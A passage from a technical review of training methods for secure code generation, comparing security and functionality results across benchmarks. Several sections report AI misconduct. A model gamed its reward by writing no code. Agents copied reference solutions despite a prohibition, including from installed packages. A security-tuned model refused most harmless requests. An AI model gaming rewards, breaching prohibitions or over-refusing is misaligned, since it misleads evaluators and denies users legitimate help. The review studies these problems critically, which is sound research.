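| None | 44.4% | 1.7% | 41.9% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| SafeCoder | 49.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% | 60.8% | 40.8% | 49.1% |
| DiSCo, supervised | 70.2% | 18.6% | 61.2% | 79.4% | 40.6% | 48.7% |
| DiSCo, DPO | 70.8% | 18.1% | 62.1% | 79.5% | 40.6% | 48.5% |
| DiSCo, SimPO | 69.7% | 18.8% | 61.9% | 79.2% | 40.6% | 48.7% |
| DiSCo, LPO | 84.4% | 31.5% | 81.1% | 84.6% | 39.0% | 46.3% |

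DPO and SimPO added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning, whereas LPO added 5 to 20 points. That fits the argument about diluted signals, but the masks may not explain the whole difference, because LPO also used a larger β and γ than SimPO and needed a higher learning rate. SecurityEval may also overstate the security of every model trained on DiSCo, because both draw on security and analyser documentation.

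The supervised stage improved the models' coding ability, and LPO then reversed part of that gain. Mistral's HumanEvalX score fell from 37.1% to 28.7% after LPO. The paper reports that LPO improves coding ability, but this is true only in comparison with the original models.

A bigger problem is that the security and coding scores come from different kinds of prompt. The security prompts ended with the heading "Security Thought", so the model reasoned about flaws before writing code, while the coding prompts went straight to the code. When Saqib and colleagues left the reasoning out of StarCoder2's training, the model's secure rate on SecurityEval barely changed, from 88.6% to 87.8%, but its HumanEvalX score fell from 38.9% to 18.8%. Perhaps training with the reasoning limits the model's defensive coding to prompts that ask for a security thought. If so, the coding scores are weak evidence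 of whether its secure programs work. They did not run functional tests on the security tasks.

Wang and colleagues did test both together, on 17 CodeGuard+ tasks, after training six models on SVEN's 803 pairs. Their averages imply that LPO raised the joint rate by roughly 10% relative to the original models, and supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs by about 3%. Their own method, SecVecCoder, also uses LPO to train a second copy of the model to prefer vulnerable code, then subtracts 1.5 times that copy's weight changes from the secure copy. SecVecCoder raised joint rates by 2.1 to 36.0 points over the original models, though on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it did worse than both SVEN and SafeCoder.

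### ProSec: provoking the model's own mistakes

DiSCo's vulnerable programs come from GPT-4o, which may not make the same mistakes as the model in training. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, collect the target model's own mistakes instead. Ordinary requests are a poor way to find them, since only about 0.7% of a standard instruction-tuning set led to flawed code. The team therefore built requests that invite flaws:

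1. **Write the scenarios.** Claude 3.5 Haiku listed situations in which programmers tend to introduce a given CWE and worked them into ordinary tasks. For instance, a request to find the first non-repeating character in a string became a request for a web page that also displays the string, which invites cross-site scripting. Haiku wrote 10,000 requests per CWE, and the team kept the 2,000 most varied.
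2. **Collect flaws and fixes.** The target model answered the requests, and a static analyser picked out the vulnerable programs. The same model then tried to repair them using the analyser's findings, and the team kept the repairs that passed.
3. **Add ordinary pairs.** For the original task, training favours the model's normal answer over the repaired program, so that it does not learn to add web-page defences to code that only prints to a screen.
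4. **Select the pairs.** The team removed broken and repetitive repairs. They then did a trial run on the security pairs and kept the ordinary answers that lost probability as the repairs gained it, since these seemed most in need of protection.

Xu and colleagues preferred repaired programs over those that passed the analyser at the first attempt, because a program can pass by avoiding the task. For instance, a model asked to list the files in a folder that the user names might always list those in a folder called `example`. However, their illustration of a proper repair would crash, because it passes a list to Python's `os.system`, which accepts only a string.

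One study used SimPO to train Phi-3-mini and CodeLlama-7B, both already instruction-tuned. It tested them on 694 CyberSecEval tasks and used a static analyser to assess the results.

| Preference data | Phi-3-mini, secure rate | CodeLlama-7B, secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| SafeCoder's pairs | 55.3% | 59.7% |
| ProSec's pairs | 66.5% | 74.0% |

The advertised gains of 25.2% and 35.4% are relative reductions in the share of vulnerable programs compared with training on SafeCoder's pairs, equivalent to 11 and 14 percentage points. Part of ProSec's advantage comes from having about seven times as much data. On a subset of the tests, Phi-3-mini reached 66.9% with SafeCoder's pairs, 71.1% with an equal number of ProSec pairs and 75.0% with all the ProSec pairs.

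The ordinary pairs were essential. In one run with only a tenth of them, 94% of the programs passed the security check, but the model's score on ordinary coding problems fell from 43% before training to 15%. With seven-tenths of them, 74% of the programs passed and the coding score was 45%.

The choice of loss also mattered. On the same subset, SimPO and IPO raised Phi-3-mini's secure rate by about 15 points, while DPO raised it by only 6. The team tuned the settings extensively only for SimPO, so these results don't rank the methods fairly. The main experiments also omit supervised fine-tuning on the repaired programs. Without that baseline, they can't be used to measure how much the comparison with vulnerable code adds.

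Xu and colleagues compared ProSec training with running the analyser on each of the original model's answers and asking the model for revisions. Up to five revisions gave a secure rate of 73.7%, close to ProSec's 75.0%, and up to ten gave 80.6%. Training mainly avoids the delay and computation of repeating this process for every request.

### TSP: branching at the risky line

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tree-like self-play (TSP), which looks for the model's mistakes at particular lines, whereas ProSec finds them by asking for whole programs. A language model reads a secure function and marks each "risk node", a point in the code where a careless programmer could have introduced a flaw. In a C function that copies text with `strncpy`, which limits the length, the risk node is just before `strncpy`, where an unsafe model might choose `strcpy` instead.

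The model in training receives the function up to the risk node and writes its own continuation. A DPO-style loss then trains it to prefer the original function over its own version. After each round, the updated model writes new continuations, so the bad examples reflect the code it currently produces. The code before the risk node is identical in both versions and cancels out in the loss, which focuses training on the code from that line onward.

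The published procedure does not check that a continuation is vulnerable. As the model improves, more of its continuations should be secure, and training will then discourage good code just because it differs from the original. The requests can also be unreliable. The request in the paper's case study is for a function that decodes data, but the reference answer signs receipts.

For Python, Chen and colleagues used SafeCoder's training data and tested CodeLlama-7B on SecurityEval's 121 tasks, with CodeQL as the judge:

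| Training | Secure rate | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.0% | 34.1% |
| Self-play on whole answers | 69.6% | 33.3% |
| SafeCoder | 73.7% | 33.9% |
| TSP | 75.8% | 34.0% |

TSP beats SafeCoder by two or three programs, so the two may be equally good. It beats supervised fine-tuning by much more. But on DiSCo, supervised fine-tuning alone added about 26 points on the same benchmark, so the benefit of preference training seems to depend on how much the model can learn by imitating the secure examples.

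For C and C++, the team trained on functions from DiverseVul, a collection of real vulnerability fixes, and used a language model as the judge. The judge found 115 vulnerabilities in CodeLlama's output before TSP and 94 after. The paper reports the same counts for Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake.

TSP works best when the flaw and its cause are close together in the code. It left 16 cases of cross-site scripting, compared with 36 for ordinary self-play. But it left seven use-after-free errors, compared with three for self-play, because the release of memory and its later use can be many lines apart, with only harmless-looking code between them. The paper also tests TSP on held-out CWEs.

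### SecCoderX: a flaw detector as the source of reward

The preference methods above need a secure answer for every request, while online reinforcement learning needs only requests and a way to score answers. However, the requests must lead the model to write insecure code. In a small pilot, *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combined a reward for passing tests with one for a clean Bandit report. Bandit found no flaws in any answer, so the security reward could not favour one program over another.

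SecCoderX, the method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, reuses datasets made for detecting vulnerabilities. Given flawed code from these datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred what kinds of project the code might belong to and wrote tasks likely to produce the same flaw. This gave 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

The detector that supplies the reward was trained on the same kind of data. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on GPT-4.1's explanations of why code was or wasn't vulnerable, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. They preferred this to static analysers, which are slow, cover a fixed list of flaws and often need code that compiles. The detector receives the CWE that the request was designed to provoke, so it has only one flaw to look for. Across four benchmarks, it caught 81% of vulnerable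 programs, but 41% of its alarms were false. The reward is therefore clearly noisy, although the detector scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 overall.

During training, the model writes ten answers to each request. The algorithm, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for the ten and less likely if it is below. The reward is:

```
reward = format + security + length + security · length · (1 + similarity)
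```

Format is 1 if the answer is in a code block. Security is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Length compares the answer with the original model's answer to the same request. It is 1 if the new one is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original program's structure remains. Three cases show the effect:

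| Answer | Format | Security | Length | Last term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Vulnerable, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty function, similarity 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |

An empty function therefore earns less than a vulnerable program. But the reward is calculated without running the code, so some broken answers can still score well. The `SELECT ?` query that SVEN produced could score almost full marks because it is about as long as a correct query and has much the same structure. The similarity term also made little difference to the combined score, which rose by half a point when the term was removed. Fewer programs worked without it, but more were secure.

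### Do the gains survive a joint test?

The developers of the first three methods measured security and programming ability on different tasks:

| Method | Judge of security | Working code tested on the same tasks? | Reported cost or scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | CodeQL and Bandit | No | About $100 for data; 48 or 192 GPU hours, depending on which part of the paper is right |
| ProSec | Static analyser | No | About $5 per CWE to write requests; training on two A100 GPUs |
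| TSP | CodeQL for Python, a language model for C and C++ | No | No total given |
| SecCoderX | Static analyser on CyberSecEval; tests that run the code on CWEval | Yes | Up to 1.2 million answers per model, from five passes with ten answers per request |

The SecCoderX paper compares SecCoderX with ProSec and SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models, all instruction-tuned. Its measure resembles the joint rate but gives partial credit, so a secure program that passes half its functional tests counts as half. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so the paper uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score how well each program does its job.

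| Model and benchmark | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, CyberSecEval | 21.0% | 18.7% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | 19.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CyberSecEval | 26.5% | 22.5% | 14.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CWEval | 30.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CyberSecEval | 32.0% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 37.3% |
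| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval | 32.9% | 16.0% | 25.0% | 34.3% |

SafeCoder and ProSec lowered the combined score in every case, by 14% to 54% in relative terms, or 3 to 15 points, when averaged over the two benchmarks. SecCoderX raised it by an average of about 10% in relative terms, or 2.0 to 3.5 points. Most of that gain came from CyberSecEval, where Gemini judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, the change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.9 points. The largest gain equals about five of the 119 tasks and could be chance.

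CodeLlama solved 26.0% of HumanEval+ problems at the first attempt both before and after ProSec training. On CyberSecEval, its secure rate rose from 64.5% to 77.0%, but its score for completing the requested task fell from 36.3% to 13.9%. Xu and colleagues had found no loss of coding ability because they measured it only on general problems.

These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, and one is unfair to ProSec. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on mistakes that ProSec had collected from CodeLlama, although ProSec depends on training a model on its own mistakes. But ProSec also did badly on the other two models, including on CWEval, which did not involve Gemini.

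The SafeCoder results seem to contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who found that SafeCoder raised the joint rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 60.0% to 75.3%. The starting models may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as pretrained, so SafeCoder's ordinary instruction data could have improved them. The SecCoderX team started from a model already trained as an assistant, and SafeCoder training cut its HumanEval+ score from 79.9% to 62.1%. Training on SafeCoder's instruction data, which date from 2024 or earlier, may have replaced the effects of better training.

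## Training reasoning models and coding agents to consider security

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so training can change that reasoning as well as the code. Such a model can often avoid a flaw when told to look for one. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, for a function that builds a welcome message for a web page. QwQ put the user's name into the page unescaped, which allows cross-site scripting. When the prompt also asked for secure code, QwQ's reasoning covered security, but its code only stripped spaces from the name and still didn't escape it.

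A more specific instruction worked better. It told the model to list the CWEs that might apply, write working code, and then check the code against the list, and it raised QwQ's joint rate on CWEval from 48.2% to 60.7%. QwQ evidently had much of the knowledge it needed but rarely used it without being prompted. SecPI, PurpCode and SecureVibe all aim to make the model use that knowledge by default.

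### SecPI: training with the instruction removed

SecPI needs no collection of known vulnerabilities. It has three steps:

1. The team took a tenth of KodCode-V1, a set of 487,000 synthetic programming problems, and asked a language model which CWEs a plausible solution to each might contain. They kept the 1,327 problems with at least one. All have Python solutions and most are easy. The most common risks are uncontrolled recursion and path traversal.
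2. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model from another family, solved each problem under the instruction to list CWEs and rule them out. The team kept its reasoning along with its code.
3. They trained the target model to produce the same reasoning and code from the problem alone.

In symbols, with *r* for the reasoning and *s* for the code:

```
(r, s) drawn from  teacher( · | security instruction, problem )
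loss = − log p_student( r, s | problem )
```

The student isn't given the instruction to consider security, so it can lower the loss only by learning to do so unprompted. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no masks and no vulnerable examples. The team did not filter out bad teacher answers, which they left to future work, so some of the "secure" code may be flawed.

Training made three passes over the data, or about 83 weight updates. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole process cost less than $100, about half of which paid for the teacher's answers.

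One of the paper's examples asks for a small logging service in Go that writes each message it receives to a file. The untuned QwQ's reasoning covered simultaneous requests but not log injection, and its code wrote the messages unchanged. After SecPI training, the model's reasoning identified the log injection flaw, and its code rejected messages containing line breaks.

### What SecPI gained and lost

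The first four numeric columns below are joint rates. LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems, measures only whether the code works. Models marked "D" are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's output.

| Model | CWEval, before | CWEval, SecPI | BaxBench, before | BaxBench, SecPI | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, SecPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
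| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 62.2% | 18.4% | 22.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 54.1% | 15.7% | 17.3% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 37.1% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 49.2% | 8.1% | 10.1% | 53.8% | 55.3% |

The team first trained every model, including the baselines, on BaxBench's format because the original models produced too few working back ends to measure security meaningfully. They turned some of the KodCode problems into 484 server specifications, combined each with 14 web frameworks, and trained on solutions that passed functional tests. Both BaxBench columns include this training, so the comparison between them is fair. But the paper also notes that the tuned QwQ beats GPT-4o on the public leaderboard, and that comparison does not separate the effect of SecPI from that of the format training.

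On CWEval, the joint rate rose even though fewer programs worked. Wang, Mündler and colleagues report the joint rate and the secure share of working code, which together give an approximate working rate. For QwQ, the results are:

| Training and prompt | Secure share of working code | Working rate (calculated) | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, task only | 57.5% | 84% | 48.2% |
| Untrained, asked for secure code | 66.1% | 82% | 54.1% |
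| Untrained, told to list and rule out CWEs | 77.6% | 78% | 60.7% |
| SecPI, task only | 87.5% | 71% | 62.2% |

SecPI lowered QwQ's rate of working code on these tasks by about 13 points, and the same calculation gives losses of 5 to 11 points for the other three models. Perhaps the added defences sometimes reject input that the functional tests expect the program to accept. The paper describes the effect on coding ability as slight, citing LiveCodeBench, where two models improved a little but QwQ and Qwen 14B-D lost about 7 points each. Each LiveCodeBench score comes from one attempt per problem, so differences of a point or two mean little.

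The tuned QwQ's joint rate is only 1.5 points higher than that of the untrained model with the detailed instruction, so the main benefit of training is that nobody has to supply the instruction. This still helps, because most programmers won't write such a prompt, and a vaguer one can make results worse. Simply asking Qwen 32B-D for secure code lowered its joint rate from 46.9% to 41.8%.

Training QwQ on a third of the problems produced most of the security gain. Its joint rate rose by almost 10 points, while its LiveCodeBench score fell from about 60% to 52%. Training on the remaining problems improved security more slowly, with little further loss in the LiveCodeBench score.

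Training on KodCode problems that the filter had classified as irrelevant to security still raised the joint rate by 7.6 points, compared with 14.0 for the relevant ones. Contest problems, which need no outside libraries, lowered it by 2.3 points. This suggests that SecPI mostly teaches models a habit of checking security, and that they learn the habit more easily from realistic code.

### Why giving the teacher the answer taught less

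Wang, Mündler and colleagues also tried telling the teacher exactly which CWEs applied to each problem. This was the most effective prompt for an untrained model. But a model trained on the resulting traces did much worse than one trained on traces in which the teacher had to find the CWEs itself.

This is because the teacher's traces skip a step when the prompt names the flaw. If the prompt for the welcome message mentions cross-site scripting, the teacher treats escaping as a requirement without working out that the message will appear on a web page and that a user controls the name. The student then learns from reasoning that starts with the flaw already identified, but in use nobody points the flaw out. The tuned QwQ had learned to work this out itself. In one attempt at the welcome message in C, it calculated how much memory the text needed, reread the task, noticed that the output was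 HTML, and only then decided to escape the name.

### PurpCode: security rules and an analyser's reward

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the University of Illinois, does give the teacher hints about the flaw. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, to write a safety analysis before its answer and to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The system won the defenders' side of a 2025 Amazon competition.

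The first stage was supervised. The model answered each training prompt with access to a set of safety rules and notes on the flaws that the prompt tends to produce. For a prompt about loading a YAML configuration file, for instance, the notes explain why `yaml.safe_load` is safer than `yaml.load`. The team sampled eight answers per prompt and trained on one that passed their checks, if any did. This stage used 12,000 code-security prompts and 20,000 others.

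The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on a larger set that includes 78,000 code-security prompts. DeepSeek R1 wrote most of these prompts, which are requests likely to lead to flaws like those in 7,288 known vulnerable programs. CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, checked the answers for vulnerabilities. At first, the model learned to get the full reward by writing no code. Liu and colleagues then changed the reward to 1 for answers that contained code and passed the analyser, 0.8 for refusals and 0 for vulnerable code.

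This closed the simplest loophole, but the code-security reward still didn't check that the code worked. Separate programming problems with tests rewarded that. A controlled experiment on Qwen2.5-14B suggests that this separation matters:

| Measure | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, first stage | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure rate (CodeQL) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
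| CyberSecEval, secure rate (CodeGuru) | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval in Python, joint rate | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+, working rate | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Harmless security requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.9% |

PurpCode's secure rate on CodeLMSec rose by 59 points, but its joint rate on CWEval, the share of programs that both work and are secure, rose by only 4 points, or one of the 25 Python tasks. The contrast is starker for SafeCoder, which scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec and 20.0% on CWEval. SafeCoder also made the model refuse most harmless requests, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of its apparent security to refusals. PurpCode doesn't have this refusal problem, but its analyser scores are still weak evidence that it writes more programs that are both working and secure.

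In SecPI's tests, PurpCode-32B had a joint rate of 30.9% on CWEval and 18.4% on BaxBench, and it solved 26.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The tuned QwQ reached 62.2%, 22.0% and 52.6% after far less security training. But most of this gap existed before SecPI. The untrained Qwen 32B-D scored 46.9% on CWEval, 16 points more than PurpCode, because it started as a reasoning model and PurpCode did not. The secure share of working code on CWEval was about the same for both, at 63.4% and 64.1%. PurpCode's developers also focused on Python, while most CWEval tasks are in other languages. Measuring what PurpCode's training added would require running the original Qwen2.5-32B on the same tests.

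### SecureVibe: agents that work on whole projects

Programmers increasingly leave whole features to agents, which are models that can search a project, edit its files and run its tests over many steps. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real Python projects. A human programmer originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The agent receives the project without the feature and a request to add it that doesn't mention security. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure.

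In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen3.5-35B on SusVibes tasks where both wrote working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden risk or to test for it. They then examined 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Solutions were more likely to be secure when the agent planned for the specific flaw (correlation 0.29), defended against it (0.47) or tested for it (0.20). Security testing in general, relevant or not, had a slightly negative correlation with security (−0.19).

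An agent can therefore do a lot of security work without addressing the actual danger. Similarly, after SecPI training, every one of QwQ's CWEval traces contained a security-related word, but on average the traces covered only about half of the relevant flaws.

SecureVibe's first stage is supervised training on 1,648 examples. In 505 of them the agent builds a feature from an ordinary request, and in 938 the request also names the flaw to avoid. In another 95 the agent works out which CWEs a feature might involve, and in the remaining 110 it writes a security test that fails on the vulnerable version of some code and passes on the secure one. The examples come from MiniMax M2.7, a larger open-weight model, and the team kept only the successful ones, which for the coding tasks meant those that passed both functional and security tests.

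### Rewards and hints

After this stage, the team tried two kinds of further training. In the first, reinforcement learning, a solution gets a reward of 1 if it works and is secure, 0.5 if it only works, and −0.5 if it fails the functional tests. As in SecCoderX, GRPO then makes above-average attempts more likely. But secure attempts are rare on some tasks. If three of eight attempts work but are insecure and the other five are broken, the average reward is −0.125, so training reinforces the three insecure attempts. Even if one of the broken attempts were replaced by a secure one, the average would be only 0.06, and training would still reinforce the insecure attempts.

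The second method uses hints to give the agent more detailed guidance. The agent first attempts a task without hints. A second copy of the same model then reads that attempt with hints about the flaw in its prompt, and computes what it would have written at each point. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards those of the hinted copy:

```
y drawn from  p( · | task )
loss = sum over t of  D( p( · | task, hints, y up to t ),  p( · | task, y up to t ) )
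```

D measures the distance between the two distributions, and the hinted distribution stays fixed during each update. For `find_user`, a hint about quotation marks in the name should make the hinted copy favour the question mark placeholder where the name goes in the query. The agent learns from that difference even if all its attempts fail the security test. The full method adds this loss to the reward training.

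GPT-5.6 Sol used the vulnerability records and the security tests to write hints at four levels of detail. The first level, which names only the CWE, barely improved security. The fourth adds specific attack inputs and the correct response to them. It helped much more, so the team used it for training. Wang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent has trouble working out how a type of flaw could become a concrete threat to the code it is writing.

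SecureVibe uses detailed hints in training, whereas in SecPI, telling the teacher the right CWE made training less effective. That may be because SecPI's student copies the teacher's whole line of reasoning, which leaves out the search for the flaw when the teacher is told the CWE. SecureVibe's agent writes its own attempt without the hints and separately practices identifying CWEs.

The team measured the following rates on two sets of tasks, averaging each rate over three runs. In PatchEval-Gen, models add features to existing projects, and in AutoBaxBench they build new web back ends.

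| Training of Qwen3.5-35B | PatchEval-Gen, working | PatchEval-Gen, joint | AutoBaxBench, working | AutoBaxBench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Coding examples only | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| Coding, planning and testing examples | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| The same, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| The same, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

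Planning and testing examples made up only an eighth of the supervised data, but a model trained on the mixture that included them scored 8 points higher on AutoBaxBench than one trained on a similar number of coding examples. Rewards and hints added much less, and those gains may be overstated. The paper describes the test tasks as held out, but its appendix assigns the same numbers of tasks, 100 and 420, to the reward and hint training.

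BaxBench and SusVibes are cleaner tests because neither supplied training tasks. SecureVibe raised the joint rate on BaxBench by up to 6.9 points, with reward training doing best. On SusVibes, the working rate rose by up to 13.6 points, and hints gave the best security. The gains extended to types of flaw missing from the training data. Wang, Peng and colleagues say the best method differed between the two benchmarks because training attempts earned the full reward about 30% of the time on AutoBaxBench, which resembles BaxBench, but only 15% of the time on PatchEval-Gen, which resembles SusVibes.

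General ability improved too. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 ordinary repair tasks from real projects, rose from 60.9% to 65.0% after supervised training and was 64.7% with hints. The team credits the practice in planning and testing, but imitating MiniMax M2.7, which scores 73.8% on the same benchmark, could also explain the rise. A control trained only on that model's ordinary coding work would help separate the two explanations. Kadam notes that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of contamination. Some solutions may therefore have been in the models' training data.

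### The gap between working and secure solutions

Even after hint training, 60.0% of SecureVibe's PatchEval-Gen solutions worked, but only 15.3% both worked and were secure. About three-quarters of the working solutions still had the flaw, almost the same proportion as before training. Results were better for new back ends, where the secure share of working code on AutoBaxBench rose from 55% to 70%.

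Stronger models have the same problem with existing projects. In *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code for 84.4% of SusVibes tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 21.5%. It therefore wrote working but insecure code for more than six in ten tasks. Kadam puts that figure at about four in ten for leading agents, so the size of the gap depends on the models and the test setup.

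Access to the original code can distort these scores. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues left the project history and the internet available, agents found and used the reference solution in 16% of 5,174 SusVibes runs, and in up to 40% for one model, even though the prompt prohibited it. An agent that copies the repaired code may look secure without having considered security. SecureVibe's developers noticed such searches and forbade online retrieval through git, but AuraForge's developers found that agents also recovered the code from installed packages.

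AuraForge tries to improve the security tests used to select training examples. Tests written by a project's own programmers often accept only the repair those programmers chose, and they rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions in AuraForge's sample. AuraForge has a language model write tests that check whether an attack succeeds, regardless of how the code defends against it. These tests rejected only 2.8% of the secure solutions and caught just as many vulnerable ones.

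The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, on another model's solutions that had passed these tests. On SusVibes, its working rate rose from 12.9% (24 tasks) to 28.0% (52 tasks), and its joint rate rose from 2.1% (4 tasks) to 5.9% (11 tasks). Most of the new secure solutions came from the model completing more tasks, since the secure share of its working code rose only from about 17% to 21%.

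## Testing on flaws and prompts not seen in training

SVEN's training pairs cover nine kinds of flaw and SafeCoder's cover 25, while the CWE list has more than 400 categories. Programmers also phrase requests in ways that don't appear in any training set. The value of security training therefore depends largely on how well the model handles requests unlike its training examples.

A model trained to write `find_user` with a placeholder may have memorised a pattern of putting a question mark where the value would go inside a call to `execute`. Or it may have learned the principle that untrusted input must never become part of a command. Both lead to the same code for database queries. Testing the model on XPath queries can help show which it learned. These queries search XML documents and are open to the same kind of attack (CWE-643), but the safe code looks different.

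Training might also teach the model only to look for flaws. A held-out CWE is missing from the security training data, but probably not from pretraining. The model may have already learned the defence, and security training may only make it more likely to use it.

| Test | If the model memorised patterns | If it learned the principle about untrusted text | If it gained a habit of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
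| Trained flaw, reworded request | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Trained flaw, another language | Gain only where the safe code looks similar | Gain | Gain |
| Related flaw, such as XPath injection | Little or no gain | Gain | Gain |
| Unrelated flaw, such as use of memory after its release | No gain | No gain | Gain, if the model knows the defence |
| Task where the trained repair is wrong | Harm | No harm | No harm |

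With SafeCoder, the share of secure code for password hashing in Python fell from 97% to 3%, which is the kind of harm a memorised repair would cause. But if a model passes a test with a reworded request, that doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

### Keeping related flaws apart

A model may have trained on examples of a flaw even if the flaw's CWE number was left out of the training data, because CWE categories form a hierarchy. CWE-119 covers any memory access outside a buffer, and CWE-125 (reading outside it) and CWE-787 (writing outside it) are special cases. He and Vechev trained SVEN on the two special cases and counted CWE-119 as held out.

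The tasks overlap as well. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the versions it reused. In one CWE-125 task and one task for the supposedly new CWE-119, the code must get the array value at a position the user chooses. In a CWE-787 task, it must copy memory from one place to another, and in another CWE-119 task, it must copy a string into a buffer. A model that has memorised a bounds check could pass both CWE-119 tasks.

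A fairer test groups flaws by the defence they need, then uses different groups for training and testing. Wang, Mündler and colleagues did this for SecPI, their method for reasoning models, by sorting 27 CWEs into an injection group and 15 into a memory-safety group. If a problem had labels from both groups, they left it out of the training data. Researchers also need to check the text of the examples, since a program labelled with one flaw may also contain a defence against another.

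The number of tasks matters more than the number of programs per task. Small models tend to write nearly the same code for a task each time, so most of StarCoder-1B's task scores in the SafeCoder tests are close to 0% or 100%. With 15 tasks, the average moves by almost 7 points if one task's score switches from one extreme to the other, even if the model writes 100 programs per task.

### SVEN on two sets of held-out flaws

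He and Vechev tested SVEN with CodeGen-2.7B on two held-out sets and checked the generated programs with CodeQL. The secure rates below exclude duplicates and programs that do not compile.

| Test set | Tasks | Original model | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained CWEs | 18 | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Four held-out CWEs | 12 | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| Thirteen other held-out CWEs | 17 | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

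The secure prefix added 33 points on trained flaws, 24 on the four held-out ones and 8 on the other thirteen. The vulnerable prefix also had less effect on held-out flaws than on trained ones. Much of what the prefixes learned applied only to the flaws in the training data.

The four flaws are buffer errors, unsafe deserialisation, file permissions and passwords written into the code. SVEN improved substantially on one of the buffer tasks, which involves array positions and closely resembles a flaw seen in training. It also improved on the deserialisation tasks and two of the password tasks, but lost 19.9 points on a file permissions task.

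The deserialisation result is harder to explain by overlap, because none of the nine flaws SVEN was trained on involves rebuilding objects from untrusted data. The secure prefix might instead rely on a shallow cue, favouring function names that contain "safe". In path traversal tasks, it makes the model choose `safe_join`, and the secure way to read a YAML file in Python is `safe_load`, so the same preference would help with both. He and Vechev did not test this explanation, but such a preference could improve results on a new flaw without giving the model a new understanding of security.

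In the larger set, He and Vechev single out clear improvements on five of the 17 tasks. One involves improper escaping of output (CWE-116), which is closely related to cross-site scripting, a flaw covered in SVEN's training. The other four involve weak cryptography, passwords stored in readable form, unsafe XML parsing and requests to addresses an attacker can choose. These are less closely related to the training flaws, so SVEN probably learned more than how to fix the nine flaws it was trained on, but it helped with only a minority of tasks.

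Neither held-out test checked whether the programs worked, so the 24-point gain might shrink considerably on a test that requires programs to be both secure and working, as SVEN's gain did on CodeGuard+.

### SafeCoder on ten held-out flaws

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on 15 Python tasks covering ten CWEs that were absent from its training data. They compared each SafeCoder-tuned model with a version of the same model that had only ordinary instruction tuning.

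| Model | Held-out flaws, ordinary tuning | Held-out flaws, SafeCoder | Change | Change on trained flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 | +24.6 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 | +21.0 |
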